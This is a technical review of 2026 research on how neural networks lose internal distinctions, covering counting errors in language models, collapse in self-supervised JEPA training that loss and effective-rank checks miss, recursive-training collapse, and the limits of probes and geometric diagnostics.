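Capacity was lower with spaces than with commas in 21 of the 22 sets of results, which supports the advice to break up runs of identical tokens. But section signs also break up runs, and capacity was lower with them than with spaces in half of the 16 models that Dai and Fan tested online, so familiarity with the format may also matter.

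Some counting errors have another cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied small models that miscounted ten repetitions of "apple". In Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "8", linear probes could predict the number of repetitions almost perfectly from every layer after the input embeddings. In Llama-3.2-3B, a block of units near the end of the network produced the wrong answer, "14". When Venkatesh replaced that block's output with its average over lists of different words, the answers came within one of the right count at all six lengths tested. The lists had at most 15 words, far fewer than the 50 or so digits at which Gemma's vectors had nearly merged.

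Some of the errors on longer sequences also do not look like collapse. If neighbouring counts merged, the last digit of the answer should go wrong first. But past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on sequences of up to 479 items. The model reasons in words before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred while writing out that reasoning.

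Dai and Fan also trained linear probes on six open models. Beyond each model's capacity, the probes did not recover the exact count from any layer tested. As the true count increased, the probe's estimate from an early layer still rose, but more slowly, while its estimate from the last layer fell. This is consistent with some loss of resolution, but they had trained the probes on shorter sequences, and a change in how the model encodes larger numbers could produce the same result.

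Text-to-speech models can lose count of repeated words. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested whether the differences between their internal states shrink from one repetition to the next. In all five models, the states moved further apart instead.

### How far reasoning and tools help

Longer reasoning did not reliably increase how far models could count. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

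The likely reason is that a written count does not mark a place among identical items. A model can write "40 so far", but nothing in the text identifies which "a" was the fortieth. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 items but could follow a chain of about 300 links between named words, where each written step identifies a place in the input. Reasoning does help with some kinds of counting, however. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that it improves counting in long inputs.

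A short program can count exactly if it receives the right data. Barbero and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model often has to copy part of its input into a tool, and might copy it wrongly. Dai and Fan tested this by telling two models to copy the sequence into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash made exact copies up to about 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to about 448. Beyond that, Gemini left out blocks of items and Claude duplicated some. Passing the tool a reference to the stored text, such as a file name, eliminates the problem because the model doesn't have to copy anything.

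### Rare words and numbers

Two tokens can also have similar vectors in a short input. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) put both members of pairs such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", and 1847 and 1849 into the same template sentences, and measured the Euclidean distance between their vectors at each layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The average distance over 150 sentences stayed near zero through most of the network and rose in the last few layers. The vectors for numbers stayed close even in the final layer.

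Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this effect to the shared context, which gives the network little help in telling the tokens apart, and to too little training on rare tokens. Input length plays no part. A token that appears once in 120 million would occur only about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, so this case is closer to one in which training seldom rewarded the distinction.

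They also prove that a single feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, cannot move two close vectors far apart unless its output is very sensitive to small changes in its input. If the vectors are δ apart, the desired outputs are C apart and the block can magnify a difference by at most L, its error on at least one of the tokens is at least (C − Lδ)/2. With C = 1, δ = 0.01 and L = 10, that error is at least 0.45. But the proof covers only one block, and later layers can magnify the difference further. The distance rises near the end of the network, which suggests that the model had kept many of these distinctions as small differences.

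Their proposed change, TIDE, gives every layer direct access to the token's identity. Extra tables store several learned vectors for each token, and each layer adds a weighted mixture of them to its output. This widened the distances, most of all for numbers. With eight tables, the loss on the rarest tenth of tokens fell by 0.704 nats, which roughly doubles the probability the model typically gives the right token. On the most common tenth, the loss fell by 0.068 nats, which raises that probability by about 7%.

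The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 63.7% with 24 tables. More than two fifths of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The tables add about 6.3 billion parameters to a 1-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement may come from extra storage rather than better separation. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report testing arithmetic or number copying, so it is unclear whether the wider distances prevent numerical errors.

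## Training runs whose collapse the usual checks miss

Researchers found most of the failures described so far after training had ended. Developers would rather catch a loss of resolution during training, but this is hard when they train without labels, because they can't track accuracy. They rely instead on the training loss and on statistics of the representations, such as effective rank. In several training runs published in 2026, at least one of these signals looked good while the network lost important distinctions. The studies test these signals rather than robustness to shifted data.

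### Learning by matching embeddings

*Self-supervised* training uses the data itself in place of labels. In one common form, a program makes two altered copies, or *views*, of an image, for example by cropping it in two ways. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and training makes the two vectors more similar. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) defines the part of the loss that does this as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

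This loss is zero whenever the vectors for the views match perfectly, even if the encoder gives every image the same vector. Training methods therefore need a safeguard. Contrastive methods push apart the vectors of different images, much as CLIP pushes an image away from the wrong captions. Other methods add a *regulariser*, such as a penalty for vectors that vary too little within a batch.

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) hides part of the input and predicts the embedding of that part from the rest. A second encoder, the *teacher*, supplies the target embedding. The teacher's weights are usually a moving average of the trained encoder's weights, so the target changes during training.

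In *complete collapse*, every input gets the same vector. In *dimensional collapse*, the vectors still differ, but only along a few of the available directions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found that contrastive methods prevent complete collapse but still suffer from dimensional collapse. It attributes this to strong alterations of the training images and to training's tendency to favour low-rank solutions.

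Dinh and Vo (2026) explain in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* how predicting embeddings can also encourage collapse. Suppose a sentence with a gap has two equally likely completions, with embeddings of +1 and −1. The best single prediction is 0, with an expected squared error of 1. If the encoder moves the embeddings to +0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01, although the model has become no better at guessing the completion. Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 sentences. The image model kept its effective rank, while the text model's rank fell and its vectors became more alike. The text result was the same in five runs with different samples of sentences.

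### RankMe and LiDAR

RankMe is the effective rank of a sample of embeddings. Garrido and colleagues computed it from 25,600 images at a time and tested it on 110 networks from five training methods. Dimensional collapse lowers RankMe, but the score is high whenever the embeddings spread evenly over many directions, even if that spread is unrelated to the content of the images.

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, tried to leave out such irrelevant variation. They make several views of each image and average their embeddings. Let B be the covariance of these averages across images, and let W be the typical covariance of the views around their own average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank calculated from the eigenvalues of

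W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2)

Suppose an encoder's vectors vary equally along ten directions. The value along one direction identifies the image, and the values along the other nine vary randomly between views of the same image. The effective rank of the centred vectors is 10, but LiDAR is about 1, because only one direction separates the images.

Thilak and colleagues tested both measures on I-JEPA, a JEPA for images, by ranking networks trained with different settings. When they varied one setting at a time, the agreement with probe accuracy was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR, where 1 means identical rankings. When they varied all the settings at random, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.84. A version of RankMe that used altered images reached 0.90, so part of LiDAR's advantage may come from the altered images rather than its formula.

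Neither measure shows whether the directions encode anything useful. An encoder that assigned each image an arbitrary vector and used it for all views of that image would score well on both. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a model's effective rank passed the study's threshold but a linear probe scored close to zero.

### A high rank after complete collapse

Effective rank also ignores the total amount of variation. If an encoder gives every input nearly the same vector, the only remaining variation may be rounding error, which can spread over many directions. *SADL* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the results of actions in simulated control tasks. All ten runs trained without a regulariser collapsed. Vectors for different inputs had an average cosine similarity of 1.000, yet their median effective rank was 69.4, compared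 with 52.7 in healthy runs.

That calculation subtracted the mean vector first. The usual form of RankMe does not, so it should have given a value close to 1 and exposed the collapse. A developer can also check the average cosine similarity, which was 0.012 in the healthy runs.

Whether a check detects collapse also depends on which layer it measures. Many methods put a small network, the *projector*, between the encoder and the loss during training and discard it afterwards. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) illustrates dimensional collapse after the projector but not before it. Sun and colleagues found that the encoder's output was worse than the projector's. After one epoch with a standard regulariser on the projector's output, differences between inputs made up about 36% of that output's squared size but only 3% of the encoder's.

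The projector used batch normalisation, which subtracts the average over each batch. Adding the same large vector to every encoder representation therefore doesn't change the projector's output, so a loss computed on that output does not penalise it. By the end of training, five of the ten runs had collapsed and the other five were degraded. Adding a penalty directly on the encoder kept all ten runs healthy and raised success on the control tasks from 31.9% to 65.0% after one epoch.

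### A lost factor and a rising rank

To test whether these signals respond to a loss of information, a researcher needs to know what the encoder should contain. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) used synthetic images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. The two training views were separate random renderings of the same factors. At each checkpoint, linear probes estimated the factors from the frozen features, and their average R² measured how readable the factors were.

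In nine of ten runs, this score rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept trending downward and RankMe rose. In the runs that Kakati examined closely, one combination of the three factors became harder to read, while two others stayed almost perfectly readable. The remaining variation had spread more evenly over the directions, and effective rank measures only how even that spread is.

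Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, and eight looked better in the declining runs than in the stable ones. Even the best alarm method, chosen with hindsight, flagged only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing that checkpoint lost a median of 0.21 in R², the same as taking the last checkpoint.

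LiDAR detected most of the declines only when Kakati mistakenly grouped images that had the same energy but different shapes. Even then, its value rose during the decline, so anyone using it as a quality score would have mistaken the decline for an improvement.

The evidence comes from one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training recipe. With the regulariser at its recommended strength, three of ten runs declined, while none of ten *masked autoencoders*, which learn to reconstruct hidden pixels, did. Nonlinear probes did not recover the missing combination, but a different readout might.

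### Graph-JEPA predictions that contain only a category

Kakati's encoders lost one combination of factors. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (Rabby and Auer, 2026) describes a model whose predictions lost practically everything specific to an item. Rabby and Auer split 57,903 scientific articles into claims, methods, results, evidence and implications, and linked the parts of each article in a small graph. A frozen text encoder turned each part into a vector, and the Graph-JEPA learned to predict the vector of a hidden claim, method or result from the other parts of the article.

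The standard checks looked good. The loss converged, and the effective rank was between 18 and 47 out of a possible 128. A linear probe identified an article's field with 87.1% accuracy from 488 labels, although the most common field made up less than 5% of articles.

The model's actual task was to find the hidden part among those of all 57,903 articles. Rabby and Auer ranked the candidates by their similarity to the prediction and calculated

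bits recovered = (1/N) log₂ N! − average of log₂ r

where N is the number of candidates and r is the position of the right one. Random ordering scores 0, and always putting the right candidate first scores 14.379. Over 4,000 queries, the Graph-JEPA scored 0.00.

Rabby and Auer propose five checks for cases like this, and each turned up something here:

1. *A baseline with no training.* Simply averaging the text vectors of the visible parts recovered 14.281 bits of a possible 14.385 on a slightly larger set of articles. The task was easy.
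2. *A positive control.* A similar predictor, trained on the text vectors and scored by the same code, recovered 14.220 bits. The test itself worked.
3. *Measurements of the predictions.* The candidates had an effective rank of 18.1, but the model's predictions had a rank of only 1.9.
4. *An audit of the target.* The links inside each article's graph follow automatically from the parts it has, so the graph adds no information to the text.
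5. *A quality check on machine-extracted targets.* Rabby and Auer considered a different task, based on evidence for and against claims, but 26% of the contradicting evidence consisted of duplicated placeholder text.

The third check places the fault on the query side, in the predictions that the search starts from. If the model makes the same prediction for every hidden claim, the search ranks the candidates in the same order for every article, even when the candidates are well separated. Rescaling the candidates improved the result by at most 0.4 bits. RankMe is normally computed on the encoder's embeddings, which had a healthy rank.

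The probe result also shows that the encoder had kept some information about individual articles, since field varies from one article to the next. But differences between articles accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in the trained vectors, and differences between claims, methods and results accounted for the other 99.61%. In text vectors from a different encoder, differences between articles accounted for 86%.

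### Why the training objective allows it

The loss in this case is the average of

‖f(c) − g(t)‖²

where c is the visible context together with the type of the hidden part, t is the hidden part, f is the model's prediction and g is the teacher's embedding. Suppose f and g both output (1, 0, 0) for any claim, (0, 1, 0) for any method and (0, 0, 1) for any result. The two always agree, so the loss is exactly zero and no other solution can beat it. A model that keeps every article distinct can also reach zero if the context determines the hidden part. The loss cannot distinguish the two solutions.

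If the target were fixed, predicting one vector for all claims would leave an error as large as the variation among claims. The shortcut works only because the teacher follows the encoder and can discard the same details. Rabby and Auer prove that this solution is among the best possible, but their proof doesn't explain why training ended there. They leave open whether training removed the detail or never built it up.

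The repair used a contrastive loss and subtracted the average vector for each type of part from the target. It recovered 14.377 bits. With only the loss changed back to squared error, it recovered 0.307 bits, even though the training loss reached 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵.

The loss clearly matters, but the role of the subtraction is less certain. An earlier contrastive run recovered nothing, which Rabby and Auer attribute to wrong answers that the model could reject by type alone. In the final comparison, a contrastive run without the subtraction recovered 14.289 bits, so some other difference between the two runs must have helped.

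A near-perfect score after the repair is not evidence of scientific reasoning, because averaging the text vectors from the same encoder recovers 13.865 bits. All the results come from one set of articles. Rabby and Auer's version of Graph-JEPA scored 0.686 on MUTAG, a standard graph dataset, below the 0.874 reported for the original, so the original implementation might behave differently. They have released their code and data.

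### Falling loss with falling rank

Effective rank reveals some failures that the loss does not show. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers on ImageNet for 1,200 epochs. One network predicted only the output of the teacher's last block, and another predicted the outputs of four blocks at different depths.

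Every ten epochs, the researchers classified images by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the representation. For the network with a single target, the accuracy of this classification and the effective rank declined after about 200 epochs and dropped sharply from around epoch 1,000. Its training loss fell steadily. The teacher lost information along with the encoder, which made the targets easier to predict.

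The healthy network's loss instead reached a minimum of about 0.32 near epoch 700 and then rose to 0.38, while accuracy and rank kept improving. Its targets had become more varied and therefore harder to predict. The loss for the eighth block rose from 0.30 to 0.54, while the loss for the last block fell from 0.38 to 0.16. A developer who compared the two runs by whether their loss was falling late in training would have preferred the failing one.

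Lowe and colleagues also tried seven training lengths for each kind of network, 14 runs in all. With a single target, runs of up to about 300 epochs showed no sign of collapse, so the collapse can go unseen in a short trial run. In longer runs, it started later as the schedule grew, roughly in step with the decay of the learning rate.

The rank check worked here because the representation the researchers measured had lost many directions. Kakati's encoders, by contrast, lost only one combination of factors, and the failure Rabby and Auer reported was in the predictions.

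### Recursive training and "silent collapse"

A related problem arises in *recursive training*, where each generation of a language model trains partly or wholly on text that the previous generation wrote. Shumailov and others found that such models gradually lose rare content. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) asks whether measurements inside the model can give a warning before ordinary scores get worse.

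Zhang uses three measures. The first two come from a fixed set of inputs, which for the language model consists of 2,000 prompts.

- *Entropy* is the model's average uncertainty about its next output, −Σ p log p over the possible outputs. It falls as the model concentrates on fewer options.
- *Representation drift* is ‖z′ − z‖² / ‖z‖², averaged over recent generations. Here z and z′ are the average representations of the inputs in one generation and the next.
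- *Tail coverage*, for a classifier, is the share of rare classes to which the model still gives a probability above a threshold. For language, Zhang uses the share of rare tokens instead.

Zhang treats falling entropy and shrinking drift as the reliable signs of collapse, and tail coverage as useful only in some settings. Shrinking drift alone is ambiguous, since a healthy model also stops changing once it has finished learning.

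The main experiment trained a small transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, in five runs. The share of generated text rose from zero to 100% over the first five generations. Zhang dated the hidden decline mainly from the point where entropy fell below half its starting value, and used drift when entropy was ambiguous. The visible collapse began when perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed there. The hidden decline came first in all five runs, at a median of generation 4, compared with generation 6 for the visible collapse.

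The two-generation lead depends on comparing a halving with a fivefold rise. Zhang's figures for GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, show how much the choice of thresholds matters.

| Generation | Entropy, unregulated | Perplexity, unregulated | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
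| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the unregulated run, entropy first fell below half its starting value at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already more than doubled from its minimum by generation 4, so anyone watching it would have seen the problem too. Entropy fell by about a quarter over the first two generations, while perplexity was improving, but this may not have been a sign of collapse, since a model can also become more certain because it is learning.

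The run with 10% real text produced a false alarm. Its entropy fell below half the starting value by generation 2, but perplexity never rose above 34.0 and later improved.

Zhang also tested how easily a declining model could recover, using four checkpoints from one TinyStories run. After brief training with 0.5% real text, perplexity was 63.9 for generation 2, 57.3 for generation 4, 92.0 for generation 6 and 123.9 for generation 8. Recovery became harder only from generation 6, the median start of visible collapse. With 10% real text and four times as many training steps, all four checkpoints recovered to a perplexity between 37 and 41.

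Reducing the share of generated text whenever entropy fell prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant share of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right constant in advance. This is a fair argument for monitoring, but the experiment did not test monitoring under changing conditions, where it might do better.

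In another test, an image classifier trained for 25 generations on its own predicted labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Entropy fell before accuracy did, but Zhang does not report how many generations earlier. Tail coverage declined later in many runs, so it was not the earliest warning.

Zhang trained small models under conditions chosen to provoke collapse, and the code was not yet public when the paper appeared. None of the other studies discussed here repeats Zhang's experiments or those of Rabby and Auer.

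## How far the diagnostics can be trusted

Every diagnostic can miss a real loss or flag a harmless change. The effective rank of Kakati's encoders rose while they lost a factor, and Zhang's entropy signal flagged a language model that later improved. Simple controls catch many of these errors.

### What a probe's accuracy establishes

A probe's *capacity* is the range of rules it can learn. A probe with too little capacity misses information in the layer, as a linear probe on encoder B misses whether a grade is even. But the probe may compute the answer itself if its capacity is too high. If a layer preserves its whole input, a large enough network trained on that layer can do as well as one trained on the raw input, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the layer has already computed.

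Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this problem. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from its activation vector. In the control task, the researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word appears, and trains an identical probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 97% on the real tags and 92% on the random ones would be weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar. A simpler probe that scored 95% and 65% would be much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on the real tags.

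This control works only when items recur, as words do. For photographs that each appear once, a better comparison is the same probe trained on raw pixels or on an untrained network's activations. Testing on held-out data is also essential, because a linear probe on 4,096 units can usually fit any labels for 500 training examples.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Showing this requires an intervention, such as Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi model's internal position.

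### Three probes for a robot in changed scenes

Probes can also help distinguish information the network has lost from information it has rearranged. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it separately on four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They trained it on each set's tasks in sequence and mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks. In familiar scenes, the model forgot almost nothing. Average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose slightly in three of the four sets.

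The researchers then changed the scenes in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera angle and the robot's starting position. In one set of tasks, the model's success rate right after learning a task was 0.79 in familiar scenes and 0.52 in changed ones. As the model learned more tasks, its success rate in changed scenes fell further, by an average of 0.16 to 0.48 depending on the set of tasks, and often reached zero.

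A robustness test therefore reveals this failure but not its cause. The model might no longer encode where objects are, or it might encode their positions in a way that its later layers decode incorrectly. To investigate, Ruiz and colleagues used three linear probes that predict a position from frozen activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for those as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

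A simplified case shows how to read the three scores. An object's position x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the encoder outputs x in familiar scenes.

| Encoder's output in changed scenes | Trained and tested on familiar scenes | Trained on familiar, tested on changed | Trained and tested on changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 3 | 1 | −8 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

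In the middle row, the old probe is always off by 3, but a new probe corrects the shift and recovers the position perfectly. In the bottom row, no probe can recover it.

Pi0 looked most like the middle row. The probe trained on familiar scenes and tested on changed ones was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the position of the robot's gripper and 92.9% for the object it was handling. For the object, this probe's median R² was −1.32 on the features that combine vision and language, and −3.33 on those that drive movement. Its squared error was therefore 2.3 and 4.3 times that of guessing the average. Probes retrained on the changed scenes usually did better, but did not match the scores from familiar scenes. Much of the information was still there in a different arrangement, but some may have been lost, because the recovery was only partial.

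The object's position is a more informative target than the gripper's, because Pi0 receives the robot's state as input and could encode the gripper's position without using its cameras.

The design can be reused for other models:

1. Choose a property that the task requires and that can be measured in both settings.
2. Freeze the model and save activations from the same layer in both settings.
3. Train a linear probe on familiar data and test it on held-out familiar data. Keep all the frames from one recording on the same side of the split, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.
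4. Test that probe, unchanged, on the shifted data.
5. Train a new probe on shifted data, with the same settings and a similar number of examples, and test it on held-out shifted data.

If the probe fails at step 3, the other scores can't show whether the shift caused a loss. Failure at step 4 but success at step 5 suggests misalignment. Failure at both means the information is gone or a linear probe can't read it. A control task or a probe on the raw input helps show whether success at step 5 is due to the representation or the probe itself.

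Ruiz and colleagues put no penalty on large probe weights. Such probes can make extreme predictions on unfamiliar data, so part of the failure at step 4 may come from the probe. They also studied one model with one random seed, and their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to realign the activations in changed scenes and check whether the robot succeeds again.

### Identifiability scores for encoders that know nothing

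With synthetic data, researchers know the factors behind every example, such as an object's size and colour. They can use *identifiability scores* to measure how well a representation recovers those factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested these scores on artificial encoders built to be good or bad in known ways.

One popular score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers pair each factor with a different unit, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation, and average the correlations. An encoder that outputs random noise should score about 0, but in one test, with half as many units as samples, it scored 0.83.

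This happens because the pairing picks out the largest chance correlations. In n samples, chance correlations are typically about 1/√n, but with m units to choose from, the expected score is roughly √(2 log m / n). For 4,096 units and 500 samples that gives about 0.18, so the 0.83 probably comes from a very small sample. Joshi and colleagues stress the ratio of units to samples, but in their formula the number of samples also matters when the ratio is fixed. They recommend reporting a noise encoder's score next to the real encoder's, which accounts for both effects.

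Correlated factors inflate the MCC as well. Suppose an encoder has two units, 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the true factors and have equal variance. The MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the encoder mixes them the same way both times.

The most serious failure among the diagnostics is that the MCC doesn't detect factors the encoder has dropped. When an artificial encoder kept one of ten independent factors, the MCC was still 1.0, because it covers only factors that are matched with a unit. The average R² of probes for all ten factors was about 0.1, which correctly reflected the loss. R² also stayed near zero for noise. However, it can't show whether each unit carries one factor or a mixture, and it can wrongly suggest that a factor is missing. For example, an encoder that keeps current and resistance has also kept voltage,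 which is their product, but the probes in the study failed to recover factors that depended jointly on two others.

### Collapse claims that failed a null test

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) withdraws several claims from an earlier version of the paper. The claims were about neural collapse in language models, where the classes are groups of similar tokens.

Part of the evidence was an average cosine. If K class averages point in directions as evenly spread as possible, every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Abrahao had measured an average close to this value, but had first subtracted the overall mean, as is usual. The centred vectors v₁, …, v_K then add up to zero, so

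0 = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² = Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ·vⱼ

If the vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) lie on two crossed lines. Their six cosines are −1, −1, 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, which average −1/3, the same as for four perfectly evenly spaced directions. The variation among the cosines would distinguish the two arrangements.

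Another claim was that groups found by a clustering algorithm were hundreds of times better separated than random groups. Abrahao tested this against a *null model*, a set of random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real activations but no linguistic structure. Clustering these points gave nearly the same separation, within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. Random groups had been too easy a comparison, because a clustering algorithm finds well-separated groups in almost any cloud of points. Real categories also shape the covariance that the null model copies, so the remaining factor is a lower bound on the learned structure.

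The result that held up is a breakdown of the variance in 14 language models. Differences between contexts accounted for 79–91% of the variance in every model but one, and broad categories for only 4–12%. Abrahao argues that this variation stores information the model needs, and proves that when a category contains two tokens, choosing between them by context requires some spread within the category. Such spread can therefore be essential in a language model, even if an image classifier might work without it.

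### Erasure counts and coordinates

To estimate how many directions encode a property, researchers sometimes train a linear probe for it, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. The number of rounds depends on the coordinates used for the activations as well as on the information in them.

Two networks that give identical outputs can need different numbers of erasure rounds. Let z be a label of +1 or −1, and let n be an unrelated number that is also +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Suppose one network holds the pair (z, n). A least-squares probe for z uses only the first number, and removing it leaves n, which is no help in predicting z, so erasure takes one round. Suppose another network holds (z, z + n). An invertible matrix turns one pair into the other, so the two networks can give identical outputs. The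 probe again uses only the first number, but erasure now takes two rounds because a new probe can predict z from the remaining z + n with 75% accuracy.

The erasure count also depends on which direction is removed. Erasure takes one round in both networks when the direction removed is the one that joins the two class averages, instead of the probe's direction. A difference in erasure counts is therefore weak evidence that one network stores a property more redundantly than another.

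### Internal change without a new answer

The networks in these examples differ internally but give the same answers. A change in input can also alter a single network internally without changing its answer. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, measured how often this happens in a spiking network, where units communicate through brief pulses and timing therefore matters. The network recognises 35 spoken words and had 86.1% accuracy on validation data. Dikmen took 100 recordings and made every possible change that moves one unit of input activity to a neighbouring 5-millisecond step, 725,070 changes in all.

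The predicted word stayed the same after 699,250 of them, but the activations at the end of the network's final block changed in 88.4% of those cases. Across all 699,250 cases, the median change was 65% of the length of the original activation vector, only slightly below the median of 70% for cases where a right answer became wrong.

Among changes that had any internal effect, the size of that effect was almost unrelated to how far the correct word's lead over competing words moved, with a median correlation of 0.05. An alarm based on the size of internal change would therefore go off constantly in this network. In two other spiking networks in the study, a large internal change can be harmless because the readouts use only the number of pulses in certain time windows. Moving a pulse within a window changes the activations but not the output.

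Accuracy also hid some failures. Averaged over the altered inputs, it rose from 84.00% to 84.54%, but for 13 of the 84 recordings the network had classified correctly, at least one alteration made the answer wrong. Five recordings accounted for 93% of these harmful alterations.

Dikmen also replaced activations in the failed runs with those from the original recording. Doing this at any one of four places inside the network restored the right answer in 79–93% of cases, averaged over recordings. Since the replacement worked at several places, a success doesn't identify a single source of the error.

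*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) gives more support for using internal change as a warning sign. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity on CIFAR-100 images, the average shift in a network's representations had a correlation of 0.73 with its error rate. Both measures are averages over many images, and both can rise as corruption gets stronger. A shift may therefore be a useful sign that a stream of data has become harder, but a poor guide to whether any one answer is wrong.

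### The Trajectory Deviation Index

Several recent proposals add a new score to report alongside accuracy. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proposes the Trajectory Deviation Index (TDI):

TDI = average distance between inputs of the same class / average distance between class centres

Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. Researchers can also compute it after adding noise to the inputs.

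Rajput's theorem is about a different quantity, how far the representation moves when the input changes slightly. Suppose the training label depends partly on a nuisance feature, such as a scanner artefact, and the best prediction changes by ρ for each unit of that feature. If the readout can magnify a change by at most L, the representation must move by at least ρ/L for each unit of the feature. Input noise with standard deviation σ then moves the representation by an average squared distance of at least σ²ρ²/L², up to a constant that depends on the data. The proof covers linear models with Gaussian data and squared error. It also requires that the nuisance feature helps to predict the training labels, so it shows that a network must respond to whatever affects those labels.

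The main experiment compared five ways of training one small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, mostly with a single random seed. Adversarial training made the representation least sensitive to small input changes but gave the worst TDI, 1.353, compared with 1.093 for ordinary training. Rajput's own method, which penalises movement under random noise, gave the best TDI, 0.904. Rajput also reports TDI for one language model and one ImageNet model, before and after applying that method.

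The TDI ranking does not consistently follow performance. Virtual adversarial training, a related method, had a worse TDI than ordinary training (1.276) but higher accuracy (79.7% against 70.4%), and a probe on its features did better on noisy images (67.6% against 52.4%).

A more basic problem is that TDI improves when an encoder loses detail within a class. With the ten disease grades and the label "at least 5", encoder A keeps only the label and has a perfect TDI of 0. Encoder B keeps the grade and has a TDI of 0.4, because grades in the same class are 2 apart on average and the class centres are 5 apart. Encoder C, with one unit per grade, has a TDI of about 2.24. TDI therefore ranks A best and C worst, although a linear readout could answer the fewest of the earlier questions perfectly from A and the most from C.

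### Geometric stability

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, asks whether the distances between inputs rank similarly in two halves of a representation's units. The measure, called Shesha, splits the units at random, calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and correlates the two rankings. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits. A score near 1 means that the two halves give nearly the same ranking.

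Raju measured stability for 170 vision models on six datasets, and tested how the measure responds to artificial transformations in 2,463 configurations of models from seven fields. Models did not need high stability to transfer well. DINOv2 ranked second of 36 model families for estimated transfer on CIFAR-10 but last for stability. This family includes the encoder used to find CLIP's blind pairs.

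Stability on clean images did not reliably predict robustness either. Its correlation with the drop in estimated transfer on corrupted images was −0.03 for CIFAR-100 and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, where more stable models tended to have slightly larger drops. But it did help predict how much a probe's accuracy varies with the choice of units. After Raju controlled for how well each model suited the task, this variation was smaller in more stable models on five of the six datasets.

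Like the erasure count, Shesha depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating one representation, which loses no information, reduced its score from 0.903 to nearly zero. Raju describes this as deliberate, because Shesha measures how information is spread across the units. A network that gave each factor its own units could also score low, because each half of the units would lack some of the factors. A low score is therefore a reason to be careful with analyses that use only some of the units, but it is not evidence of lost resolution.

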